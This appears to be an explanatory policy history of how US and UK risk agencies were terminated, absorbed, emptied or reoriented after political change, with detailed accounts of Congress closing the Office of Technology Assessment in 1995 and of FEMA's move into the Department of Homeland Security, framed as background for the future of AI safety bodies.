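# How government risk agencies fared after political change, and what this suggests for AI safety bodies

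## Ways a government can end, absorb, empty or redirect an agency

A risk agency is a public body whose main task is to foresee, prevent or prepare for rare and severe harm, such as a pandemic, a large earthquake or a new technology that turns out to be dangerous. Some write warnings for legislators, while others keep emergency plans or test products. In most years the harm does not occur, and governments that did not create the agency have to decide whether to keep funding it.

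The US Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised it on the effects of new technology. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which prepares for disasters and responds to them, lost its independence when it became part of a new department. The White House has had several offices for pandemics, and the latest has almost no staff. More recently, governments have set up similar bodies for artificial intelligence. One is a testing center in the US Commerce Department that began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI, and took its present name, CAISSI, in 2026.

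It is hard to judge whether such a body survived, because an agency can keep its name and lose nearly everyone who worked there, or the same people can go on doing much the same job in the same building under a different name.

### What keeps an agency going

A US agency needs a legal basis, money, a head and staff. Different people control each of these, so an opponent who fails with one can try another.

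An agency's firmest legal basis is a statute, in which Congress creates it and assigns its duties. Presidents also create offices by executive order, and department heads create many more on their own authority, according to *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, whose researchers work for Congress. Richard Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 through a reorganization plan, which took effect unless the House or the Senate voted it down. Congress later let the president's power to submit such plans expire. In March 2025, a House committee approved a bill to renew it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority*. Whichever route a government takes, the law or order also gives the agency a task, called its *mandate*.

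The Heritage Foundation's *The President's Reorganization Authority* states that a president may abolish an office that a president set up but may not reorganize the government against an act of Congress. In his 1973 budget message, Nixon requested no further money for the Office of Economic Opportunity, which Congress had established by statute, and the head of the office told grantees to start winding down. A federal court stopped the closure. Congress had ordered the grant programs to run until June 1975, and the court held that the head of the office had no power to end them or close the office without new legislation.

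New legislation normally takes the House, the Senate and the president. It is easiest under *unified government*, when one party holds the presidency and both houses of Congress. Under divided government an agency's defenders are more likely to hold one of the branches, as Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out. (Lewis's data use the House alone to measure whether the majority has changed.)

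A statute protects an agency less than it seems to, because Congress often gives a task to the head of a department and lets that person decide which office does it. For example, the secretary of homeland security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service to another part of the department in 2003 and back in 2005, without a new law either time.

A government can also act through an agency's funding. In the United States, an *authorization* is a law that creates an agency or permits its work but doesn't provide money. An *appropriation* is a law that provides the money, normally for one year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, Congress's rules keep the two apart so that members can debate policy and funding separately. An "authorization of appropriations" is a different thing, a provision recommending that Congress later provide money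 for a purpose. No general rule requires one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked 17 cabinet-level agencies for its report *Federal Budget* (2025). It found a permanent authorization for every agency, but no authorization of appropriations that covered the whole of any of them.

An agency established by a permanent law can still need a new vote for its funding every year. Congress authorized OTA in 1972 and ended its funding in 1995, but never repealed the 1972 act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The reverse happened to the Renegotiation Board, which recovered excess profits from defense contractors. Its authorization lapsed in 1976 when Congress failed to renew it, but Congress kept funding it until March 1979. *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability* (Libgober 2020)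 describes how the Board worked through its backlog while its legal authority was unclear, recovered more than before and even issued new rules of doubtful validity. Two cases do not prove much, but in both the organization lasted as long as its funding did.

A program can keep its funding and still lack the staff to run it. The president chooses who leads most executive agencies, and those leaders decide whom to hire and let go. In August 2026, the Associated Press reported that Congress still funded programs at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, including ones on drowning and Alzheimer's disease, that had too few staff to function (*CDC Has Zombie Programs. Congress Funds Them, But Few People Are Left*). Democrats called this illegal.

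An opponent who acts later in this sequence needs fewer people to agree. Repeal takes both houses of Congress and normally the president. Appropriations need both houses every year, so one chamber may be enough to block them. Leaving a post vacant takes only the president. A court may still step in, as one did in 1973, but courts have seldom ruled on the reorganization powers that past presidents held. The Congressional Research Service suggests this may be because challengers struggle to show standing, the personal stake that a lawsuit requires.

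To protect an agency from such changes, its designers sometimes add *insulation*, meaning features that limit a president's or legislature's control, such as fixed terms for its leaders or a separate route for its budget.

### Four outcomes

*Termination* is the end of an agency as a separate organization, whether or not its tasks continue elsewhere. An agency is separate if it has its own head, staff and boundaries, so a bureau inside a department can qualify. An agency ends when it loses its legal basis or its funding. Congress ended OTA by stopping its appropriation.

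*Absorption* is the transfer of an agency into a larger body whose head then controls its staff, money and priorities. The agency still has a legal basis, but opponents or reformers have rewritten it, and the agency must compete for attention within the larger body. For example, FEMA became part of the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in November 2002.

A government *empties* an agency when it leaves the agency in law but doesn't appoint the leader or hire the staff it needs to work. The White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy went from 15 employees in 2024 to two in 2026, according to SEJ's *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026).

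In a *reorientation*, an agency still has a law, a budget, a head and a staff, but its task has changed. After the 2010 election, a new British government considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency, then kept it but took away its work on food labeling and authenticity (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016, *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*).

These categories can overlap. In the mid-1990s the National Biological Service, a science agency in the Interior Department, stopped being a separate agency and most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey, so it was both terminated and absorbed. FEMA was only absorbed, because it kept its name and its own organization inside the new Department of Homeland Security.

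### Name, organization, function, mandate

It is less confusing to consider four things separately: the agency's name, its organization, its function (the work someone actually does) and its mandate (the work the law requires someone to do).

OTA's name and organization ended in 1995, but its mandate is still in law. Part of its function came back at GAO, which Congress has pushed to do technology assessments since 2002. The pandemic office, by contrast, still has its name and mandate, but its staff has fallen from fifteen to two, who probably cannot do the same work.

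An agency's functions often outlast the agency. When Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board inside the Transportation Department to carry on the remaining work. The Bureau of Mines, which Congress closed the same year, is a less common case because Congress also cut its staff and most of its functions.

Even if the work usually continues somewhere, Lewis argues that the organization matters because an agency's place in government, number of political appointees and closeness to the White House all affect policy. This seems especially important for a risk agency, whose whole job was preparing for a rare disaster. In a larger body, that becomes one job among many, under a head with more urgent work.

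### When has an agency died?

Scholars who study how long agencies live must first decide what counts as the end of an agency, and they have decided differently. Libgober asks whether an agency has ceased to exist if it is no longer a legal person but its former staff carry out the same functions under a new legal entity. A scholar who counts this as an end will find a high death rate in a government where one who doesn't will find long-lived agencies.

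The Commodity Exchange Authority shows why it can be hard to say whether an agency has ended. It regulated futures trading from within the Agriculture Department until 1974, when Congress replaced it with an independent commission and moved the staff across. The Authority formally ceased to exist, but according to one commentator, its employees were delighted with the change.

Libgober gets around the problem by using federal personnel records from 1974 to 2016 to track the staff of agencies that Congress had closed after a perceived failure. He found that closure usually had no discernible effect on their employment. Employment is a sensible measure of whether a government punishes bad performance, but a weaker measure of whether the agency's work continues, because employees can stay in federal jobs without ever working on the same subject again.

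Herbert Kaufman, whose 1976 book began the debate, found only 27 deaths among 421 agencies, by Lewis's account. Lewis found that about six in ten of the agencies created after 1945 were gone by the end of 1997. Part of the gap comes from how they defined an agency's death. Kaufman treated an agency as alive while it kept its organizational boundaries. Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed. He did not count a change of name alone or the transfer of a whole agency to a larger one. The samples also differ. Kaufman compared agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he would have missed an agency created in 1930 and closed in 1950.

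In *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) ordered twelve later studies from the definition that finds the most continuity to the one that finds the most change. They think scholars choose a definition according to their interests. Scholars of political control record even a renaming because they see it as an act of power, while scholars of institutions see an organization adapting and count it as dead only when it disbands.

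Across the twelve studies, the share of agencies that ended ranged from 37% to 75%. These shares are not comparable because some studies followed their agencies for much longer than others. A study of New Deal agencies found that 75% had ended and a study of 153 organizations found that 72% had, but the annual rates were 1.0% and 3.1%. Researchers therefore prefer the *hazard rate*, the chance that an agency ends in a particular year if it has lasted until then. If 100 agencies reach their tenth birthday and three close before their eleventh, the hazard rate at that age is 3%.

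The yearly figures suggest that definitions matter. The lowest, 0.4%, comes from the study at the continuity end of the line, and the highest, 3.1%, from the study at the other end. But the rates in between do not rise steadily. One study near the continuity end found 2.3%, almost twice Lewis's 1.2%. The studies also cover different countries and kinds of agency, so nobody can say how much of the spread comes from definitions alone.

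The statistics are worst at detecting emptying and reorientation, which can need the fewest votes. Kuipers and colleagues propose replacing "termination" with "transition", which covers any renaming, merger, split, abolition or change of superior. That would help, but their list omits loss of staff, so an office with two employees and an intact statute would show no transition. Lewis concedes that the death rate could be higher if it included agencies whose mission had changed beyond recognition. By most definitions the Food Standards Agency survived the changes of 2010, but the National Audit Office linked those changes to the later scandal over horse meat in beef ready meals sold in Britain.

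### A hard example

In 1949 the National Archives Establishment, an independent agency, moved into the new General Services Administration. It became the National Archives and Records Service and gained new responsibilities for government records. (The General Services Administration was not a cabinet department, but the loss of independence was the same.)

Lewis treats the result as a new agency because its name, location and responsibilities had all changed. Van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues disagree in *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (2018), because Wayne Grover remained the leader and the staff and building were the same. Their position is a little awkward, since they also list absorption into another office as a form of death. Greasley and Hanretty would presumably side with Lewis, because they argue that an agency's reputation attaches to a particular named body,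 so the public has to form a new opinion when it is merged or renamed.

The agency's name changed, but the organization continued under someone else's control. Its function also continued, and its mandate grew. In the terms set out above, the agency was absorbed but not terminated. Considering name, organization, function and mandate separately avoids having to decide whether the agency as a whole survived. How far a task can change before the agency is doing something else is still a matter of judgment.

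An agency's name can affect how it is classified in the data. The Social Security Administration became independent in 1994 and took on some new responsibilities, but Lewis did not count it as a new agency because it kept its name. By the same rule, FEMA's move into Homeland Security would not count as a death.

| Body | What happened | Outcome | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Congress created it in 1972 and ended its funding in 1995 | Termination | The mandate, in an unrepealed statute; part of the function, at GAO from 2002 |
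| Federal Emergency Management Agency | It joined the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in November 2002 | Absorption | The name and the organization, under the department's head |
| White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy | It had 15 employees in 2024 and two in 2026 | Emptying | The name and the mandate |

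## How Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment because it did not trust the technical advice from the executive branch. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, members had to vote on antiballistic missiles, a supersonic airliner and the future of the Apollo program, and much of the evidence came from the agencies seeking the funding. In *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, Kunkle (1995) argues that rivalry between Congress and the executive branch mattered more to the office's creation than worry about technology. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

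Richard Nixon signed the Technology Assessment Act that October. Under the act, the office was to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of new technology.

### How a request became a report

The office's board had six senators and six representatives, with each chamber's seats split evenly between the two parties, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for a term of up to six years and could remove the director early.

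Only a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could start a study, and normally a chair asked for one. The office then wanted the senior member of the other party on that committee to agree, and the board had to approve the request, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a history that draws on interviews with former staff. A small team did the research with help from an advisory panel that included people who disagreed with one another. The office consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year across all its studies. A typical study took 18 to 24 months and cost about half a million dollars. The report set out several policy options and their likely consequences but did not recommend one.

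The office produced about 750 publications in a little over two decades, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. In fiscal 1995 it had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. (The Congressional Research Service gives $21.3 million, after a small mid-year cut. It also notes a legal limit of 143 staff employees, so the figure of 190 probably includes contractors.)

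In 1983 a congressional committee asked the office to look into the polygraph, or lie detector. The staff reviewed all the published research but did no experiments. They found no scientific support for using the test to screen employees. In criminal investigations it detected lies more often than chance would, but with error rates that "could be considered significant". In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited employers' use of the test. The New Atlantis credits the report with a large part in this. Other things may have influenced the law in those five years, but few of the office's reports are so clearly linked to a law.

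Some of the office's work dealt with rare disasters. In 1993 it published two reports on weapons of mass destruction. A former staff member recalled that members of Congress hunted for copies after the anthrax attacks of 2001, six years after the office closed. Leary (1995) reported in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* that the studies the office had to abandon included one on keeping such weapons from terrorists and small states.

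### From the election to the closure

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, taking the House for the first time in four decades. They had promised to cut Congress's spending on itself. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, became chairman of the Senate subcommittee that writes Congress's budget, and by March 1995 he had said he intended to end the office's funding in the next fiscal year. The House never formally appointed its six members to the office's board for the new Congress, so only the Senate half of the board was in place while Congress debated the funding.

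Mack held a hearing on May 26. AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995) describes Republican senators Orrin Hatch and Charles Grassley and Democratic senator Edward Kennedy defending the office. Mack praised its work but did not change his mind. On June 8 the corresponding House subcommittee voted to eliminate the office.

The office did better on the House floor. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, moved to restore its funding. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who sat on the office's board, proposed a cheaper version that would give it $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress. The House voted 228 to 201 for Houghton's version on June 21, but then rejected the amended proposal 214 to 213. Democrats protested that Republican leaders had ignored two members still trying to vote, according to AIP's *Office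 of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). The leaders agreed to cancel the result.

Before the new vote on June 22, Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the bill, told members that Speaker Newt Gingrich strongly opposed the amendment, but it passed 220 to 204. Republicans held the majority, so some of them must have voted for it. The Congressional Research Service later wrote that the House had not passed the amendment, but the roll call appears in *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), part of the Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates.

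The Senate, however, voted to close the office. Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, offered an amendment with $15 million for the office and a plan to merge it with two other congressional agencies by 2002. Two of his five cosponsors were Republicans. On July 20 Mack moved to table the amendment, which would kill it without a direct vote, and won by 54 to 45, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995). The motion would have failed if five of its supporters had voted against it.

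A conference committee of members from both chambers then had to write a single bill. Packard had already promised to fight there to shut the office down, and nearly all the other Republican conferees seemed to oppose it too. The conferees agreed on July 27 to close it. They agreed with Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, who called the office "a luxury", according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a report by an association of social science groups. The final bill took back $14,999,000 from the Congressional Research Service, almost exactly the sum the House had voted for the office, and provided $3,615,000 for an "orderly shutdown", according to Packard's summary in the Congressional Record (1995).

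Members could now only accept or reject the whole bill, and few were going to reject Congress's entire budget over one small office. The House passed it by 305 to 101 on September 6, and the Senate by 94 to 4 on September 22, according to Voteview's *104th Congress > House > Vote 624* and *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 461*. The office closed on Friday, September 29, the last working day of the fiscal year. Its staff spent the final weeks rushing out reports, some as photocopies because there was no time to print them.

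### The president's veto

Bill Clinton vetoed the bill, H.R. 1854, on October 3, four days after the office closed, for reasons unrelated to the closure. Congress had finished only two of its 13 annual spending bills, and Clinton did not think it should fund itself before the rest of the government. His veto message, *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval the Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill* (1995), does not mention the office. In it, he called the bill "disciplined" and said he would otherwise sign it.

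The House sent the vetoed bill back to committee on October 12. Congress then passed a replacement, H.R. 2492, which Clinton signed on November 19. *104th Congress Public Law 53* again provided $3,615,000 to close the office and limited it to 17 employees during the closure. The money ran out by the end of February 1996.

Clinton had some reason to defend the office, since his science adviser, John Gibbons, had directed it for 14 years. But AIP predicted in July that Clinton would probably not confront Congress over how it ran its own business, and he did not. Divided government usually gives an agency's defenders a veto to bargain with, but the veto helped this office much less because it belonged to Congress.

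### The case for closing it

Packard and Mack wanted Congress to cut its own budget before cutting others, which Packard called "legislative rightsizing". Republican leaders sought $200 million in savings from the $2.4 billion legislative budget. The office accounted for about 11% of those savings but less than 1% of the budget. Closing it completely saved only $15 million more than Houghton's plan, which would have saved $7 million. Fazio pointed out that the House bill was already $26 million under its spending limit before anyone tried to restore the office.

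One study may have saved far more than that. In 1994 the office reviewed a Social Security Administration plan to spend over $1 billion on new computers, and Congress used the office's options to save several hundred million dollars, according to The New Atlantis. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, deserves some of the credit because it had already found problems with the plan.

The amount of money mattered less to Republicans than showing that they would give up a whole agency of their own, which a smaller office inside the Library of Congress would not have shown. Their reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, but the gesture seems to have won them little. The political scientist Bruce Bimber found that the press mostly treated the closure as short-sighted, or as the loss of another congressional perk like free ice deliveries.

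The complaint that reports came too late is better supported. Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said they often appeared after Congress had made its decision. The office's last director, Roger Herdman, admitted that this sometimes happened, but said staff could give Congress interim reports or testify during a study. They testified 38 times in 1994. Former staff also argued that they worked on slow-moving problems that would come before Congress again, which is plausible for nuclear proliferation but less so for a bill due for a vote next month. Even Walker thought the office had "done a pretty decent job in some areas, in long-term studies". His complaint was a better reason to ask for shorter reports as well than to close the office, especially since Herdman had already begun to speed up its work and one of the proposed substitutes, the National Academies,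 was often slower.

Packard told the House that other agencies did "the same thing" as the office, naming the Congressional Research Service and GAO. Opponents had raised this objection before the office existed, and Jim Sasser, a Democratic subcommittee chairman, repeated it in 1979. But the Senate Appropriations Committee undercut it in the same report that recommended closing the office. The committee objected to the House plan to merge the office with the Congressional Research Service, writing that the two had "quite different" purposes, procedures and methods, and that combining them would substantially harm the research service. Grassley made a similar point about GAO. Only 4% of its staff had doctorates, against 58% at the technology office, and GAO had relied on the office for the scientific parts of its own studies. Congress was also cutting GAO's budget by a quarter over two years,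 which would make it harder for GAO to take on more work.

Mack also complained that the office had strayed from technology, citing its report on estimates of national health spending. He told the Senate that the office had written nothing about the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator and one of the biggest scientific projects Congress had debated in years. Hollings replied that the office could study only what committees requested, and that the chairmen, who already supported the collider, "did not want that study". Their exchange (Congressional Record, 1995) suggests that committee chairs, because they controlled the agenda, could keep the office away from the projects where an independent view was most useful.

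Many Republicans also believed that the office was biased against them, although they seldom gave this as a public reason for closing it. In 1984 it had published a background paper on Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The author, a physicist on contract, thought the plan's chance of success was too remote to be a basis for national policy. The paper had not gone through the usual advisory panel. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the staff of trying to discredit the plan, though it also thought the office's quality controls were as careful as those of its sister agencies. The office's two later reports on the subject were more thorough but still offered little support for the plan.

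Some evidence suggests that the office leaned left. Former employees told The New Atlantis that 80 to 90% of their colleagues were Democrats, and one thought left-of-center views got into many reports. Democrats also held the House from the office's creation until January 1995, so the House chairmen who requested studies in those years were all Democrats. But the office's reports on deregulation annoyed Democrats, and Republicans who knew it well, such as Grassley and Houghton, were among its strongest defenders. Mack said the quality of its work was not his concern. The staff probably did lean left, but impressions and a few disputed reports are not enough to show that the office's work as a whole was slanted.

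### Neutrality and its cost

Partisanship had nearly destroyed the office once before. In its early years, board members placed their own aides on the staff. In 1977 the first director, Emilio Daddario, resigned abruptly, and a Republican quit the board, complaining that Kennedy, its chairman, had turned it into a "one-man operation". Newspapers reported that Kennedy had pushed Daddario out to make room for an aide, which both men denied. The next director, Russell Peterson, insisted on choosing the staff himself, even after a senator threatened to halve the budget. Gibbons took over in 1979 and kept the office out of fights.

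Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* uses this history to argue that experts' political strategy depends on the institution they serve. The office had to satisfy two parties, two chambers and many committees, and for a long time it survived by refusing to side with any of them. According to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one more liberal, reported in 1991 that members of both parties considered the office highly credible, largely because it avoided firm positions on policy.

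Because the office never helped one side win, few members of Congress would fight for it. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," Gibbons told Leary. Congressional Quarterly wrote in February 1995 that the office had "no large, protective constituency, so it's an easy kill".

Bimber also observed that the office's role was less formal than those of the other congressional agencies. Congress could pass any bill without requesting a technology assessment, or after ignoring one. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, was about the same size but had a more formal role. Earlier in 1995, Congress had passed a law that let members object to bills imposing large costs on states, and the procedure depended on the budget office's estimates. On the day the House voted to save the technology office, another Republican was asking for an extra $1.1 million so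 that the budget office could do this work. The budget office ended the year with $24.3 million and up to 232 positions.

Neutrality can't fully explain the closure, because the Congressional Research Service was also neutral and it survived. It answered about half a million questions a year from members of every rank, while the technology office worked mainly for committee chairs. The 1994 election removed the Democratic chairmen, who had been the office's main users, and most of the newly elected Republicans hardly knew it existed. Narrow access may therefore have hurt the office at least as much as its refusal to take sides. The two are hard to separate with a single case, since both came from a wish to keep the office out of partisan politics.

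The office won a majority in the House and 45 votes in the Senate, but the Speaker and the two subcommittee chairmen who wrote the bill did not support the office. Their support mattered most because the agency needed a new appropriation every year.

### What replaced it

For several years, nothing replaced OTA. Congress asked the National Academies for more studies, but by one analysis the number soon fell back to its earlier level. In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment, which led to a 2002 report on using fingerprints and other body measurements at the border. The New Atlantis considered the report impressive, but an outside review judged it only minimally useful to Congress. GAO, which mostly audits existing programs, had little experience in this kind of policy analysis.

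The work remained small until 2019, when GAO set up a separate Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team at Congress's urging. The team began with 49 people and planned to grow to as many as 140. In September 2025 GAO said it had published close to 40 technology assessments since 2019, or about six a year (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). At its peak, OTA published 20 to 30 reports a year, or about 50 counting shorter publications.

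| | Office of Technology Assessment | GAO's science and technology team |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Its own act, passed in 1972 | No statute for technology assessment as of 2020; Congress gave instructions in reports on spending bills |
| Oversight | A board of 12 members of Congress, half from each party | The head of GAO |
| Staff | About 190 in 1995 | 49 in early 2019, with plans for up to 140 |
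| Scope | Technology assessments and related advice | Technology assessments, audits of science programs, guides to good practice, technical help and short explainers |
| Output | About 750 publications in two decades | 16 assessments from 2002 to April 2020; close to 40 from 2019 to September 2025 |

GAO's team and the old office are less alike than their staff numbers suggest, because GAO's team spends part of its time on audits and guides. It also publishes two-page "Spotlights" on subjects such as AI agents. These are much quicker to read than the old office's reports and address the complaint about lateness, but they cannot go into nearly as much depth.

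Technology assessment now also depends on what happens to GAO, a much larger agency. A 2025 House spending bill would have cut GAO's budget by about half. GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that the agency would lose 63% of its staff and have to cut back on science and technology work. GAO said it would keep the team in any case. The proposed cut was part of a larger fight over GAO, so technology assessment could have suffered badly even if no one objected to that work.

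### Attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen the office just by funding it and appointing a new board. Members have tried repeatedly. In 2001 Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, introduced a bill to restore its funding, which had 87 cosponsors, nearly all Democrats. In 2004 Holt proposed spending $30 million on a similar center inside GAO, but the House rejected the proposal 252 to 115, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). Defense One's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reports that another attempt to reopen the office failed 217 to 195 in June 2018, largely along party lines.

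Congress came closest to reopening the office in 2019, when the Democratic-controlled House included $6 million for it in its spending bill. The final version gave the office nothing and added $40 million to GAO's budget instead. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) attributes much of this to a review that Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration. The reviewers recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service. They did not evaluate reopening the office because they thought Congress had already chosen GAO for the job. One of them, Michael McCord, told a House committee that he did not think reopening it would be a terrible idea, but he doubted that an office Congress had declined to fund for 25 years would have lasting support.

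So GAO's work, which began as a partial substitute for OTA, had become a reason not to restore it. Republican opposition does not fully explain why OTA remained unfunded. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2009–2010 and again in 2021–2022, and did not fund the office either time. In 2007 a Senate committee under Democratic control decided against a separate office because of the cost, and recommended $750,000 for a permanent function at GAO.

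Congressional interest in the office has also declined. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in 2019 to rename and update the office, with 51 cosponsors, including one Republican. The next two versions had 31 and 11. In the Senate, the Republican Thom Tillis sponsored companion bills in two Congresses, but his staff said in 2025 that he did not plan to sponsor another. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million for the office in the fiscal 2026 budget. Takano's staff told Duffany late that year that they still expected to reintroduce the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

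## What happened to disaster preparedness when FEMA joined Homeland Security

Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, FEMA sends money and staff to disasters across the country, and Congress has never come close to closing it. Even so, FEMA lost control of much of the government's preparedness work when it moved into the Department of Homeland Security in 2003.

### From civil defense to hurricanes

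Jimmy Carter created FEMA in 1979 as an independent agency whose director answered to the president. It combined offices for disaster relief, flood insurance, fire prevention and civil defense (protecting the public in a war). Earlier presidents had combined some of these jobs. In 1953, for example, Harry Truman put the civil defense agency in charge of coordinating disaster relief (Hogue and Bea, 2006, *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization*).

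Preparing for natural disasters overlaps with preparing for attacks, because people need shelter and medical care after an earthquake or a bombing, but the two jobs also compete for staff and money. Under Ronald Reagan, FEMA put much of its effort into preparing for nuclear war, including secret plans to keep the government running after an attack. *Transfer of FEMA to the Department of Homeland Security* (Bea, 2002) notes that the agency struggled to divide its resources between national security and natural disasters.

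After Hurricane Hugo hit South Carolina in 1989, Senator Ernest Hollings called FEMA's staff "bureaucratic jackasses". Hurricane Andrew did even more damage to the agency's reputation. It destroyed tens of thousands of homes south of Miami in August 1992, and three days later the county's emergency director, Kate Hale, asked on television where the federal help was. President George H. W. Bush sent troops and put the transportation secretary in charge of the federal effort, bypassing FEMA's director.

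Some members of Congress wanted to abolish FEMA. House committee staff had described it as a dumping ground for political appointees, and the National Academy of Public Administration concluded in a 1993 review that the government should either repair or close the agency. FEMA was independent throughout these years, so independence alone did not make it competent.

### How FEMA earned its freedom of action

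Bill Clinton chose James Lee Witt to run FEMA in 1993. Witt had led Arkansas's emergency agency and was the first FEMA head with that kind of experience. He cut back the national security work and moved people and equipment to natural disasters. He also gave more weight to mitigation, which means acting before a disaster to reduce the damage, for example by buying out houses on flood plains. FEMA had often waited for a governor's formal request before acting, but under Witt it began moving supplies and teams toward a storm before landfall. The agency did well in the Midwest floods of 1993 and the Los Angeles earthquake of 1994. Clinton later gave Witt a seat in the cabinet.

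The political scientist Patrick Roberts explains this recovery in *FEMA and the Prospects for Reputation-Based Autonomy* (2006), using an idea from Daniel Carpenter's history of American agencies. Carpenter argues that if an agency convinces many different groups that it does valuable work no one else can do as well, politicians find it risky to overrule the agency. They begin to defer to it, and its leaders can then choose their own priorities.

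FEMA first narrowed its attention to a job that the public could see. Witt relied on "all hazards", the principle that the same plans and equipment should serve for any catastrophe, which professional emergency managers already favored. It gave FEMA a reason to respond to floods with trucks and radios bought for nuclear war. Governors and members of Congress from both parties saw help arrive quickly and praised the agency, which made it easier for Witt to move still more resources away from civil defense. In 1994, Congress repealed the civil defense law and put what remained of it into the main disaster relief law.

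Roberts's account of the 1990s is persuasive, but it also suggests why FEMA's gains were fragile. The agency's freedom depended heavily on one director, Witt, and his close relationship with one president. Joe Allbaugh, who succeeded Witt in 2001, had managed George W. Bush's election campaign and had no background in emergency management. FEMA was also known for its work after natural disasters, so it had a weak claim to the money Congress was about to spend on counterterrorism.

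### What moved in 2003

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Homeland Security Act, which President Bush signed on November 25, 2002. FEMA moved into the new department on March 1, 2003. According to Bea, it had roughly 2,600 full-time positions and 3,000 to 4,000 reservists it could call up for disasters. Its annual budget authority had ranged from under $1 billion to over $12 billion, depending mostly on how much disaster aid Congress had to fund that year.

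FEMA became the main part of a division called the Emergency Preparedness and Response Directorate. The act also moved several offices from other departments into the directorate, including a national network of emergency medical teams and the national stockpile of medicines. On paper, this gave the people responsible for disaster response more resources.

FEMA did not gain the largest new source of preparedness money. The Bush administration had proposed a $3.5 billion program for police, firefighters and other first responders, and it wanted an office inside FEMA to run it. That office would also have taken over the work of a rival, the Justice Department's Office for Domestic Preparedness, which made grants for terrorism preparedness. Congress instead kept the Justice Department's office, moved it to Homeland Security's Border and Transportation Security directorate, and transferred FEMA's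 terrorism preparedness work there.

| Work | Before the 2002 act | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Response, recovery and mitigation | FEMA, which reported to the president | Emergency Preparedness and Response directorate |
| Terrorism preparedness grants and training | Split among several agencies, mainly FEMA and the Justice Department | Border and Transportation Security directorate |
| Emergency medical teams and the national stockpile | Department of Health and Human Services | Emergency Preparedness and Response directorate |

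Supporters of Congress's choice argued that the Justice Department's office already worked with police forces and had experience making grants to prepare for chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. Critics replied that FEMA had made grants to firefighters and emergency managers for years, and that splitting preparedness between two directorates defeated the purpose of a single department. The act required the terrorism office to "cooperate closely" with FEMA, but no official below the secretary of homeland security had the authority to settle disagreements between them.

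The secretary of homeland security gained the most control. FEMA's director had reported to the president but now reported to the secretary, who ran a department of roughly 170,000 people and could move work between its offices. Soon after the transfer, FEMA's grants to fire departments and local emergency managers went to the terrorism preparedness office. In July 2005 Secretary Michael Chertoff announced a further reorganization that would move most of FEMA's remaining preparedness functions to a separate directorate, leaving FEMA with response, recovery and mitigation.

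The change of party in the White House does not fully explain this shift, because the September 11 attacks changed what both parties wanted the government to prepare for. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in January 2001, and even before the attacks Allbaugh was less enthusiastic about mitigation than Witt had been. But Bush at first opposed creating a new department, while Joseph Lieberman, a Democratic senator, introduced a bill for one in October 2001. The Senate passed the Homeland Security Act by 90 to 9.

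### Grants and exercises for the last attack

The department soon spent far more on preparing for terrorism than for natural disasters. In July 2005, a month before Hurricane Katrina, GAO reported that almost three-quarters of the department's first-responder grant money that year went to programs aimed specifically at terrorism. The department had also written 15 scenarios to guide national planning and exercises. Twelve described terrorist attacks, and the other three described a major hurricane, a major earthquake and a flu pandemic.

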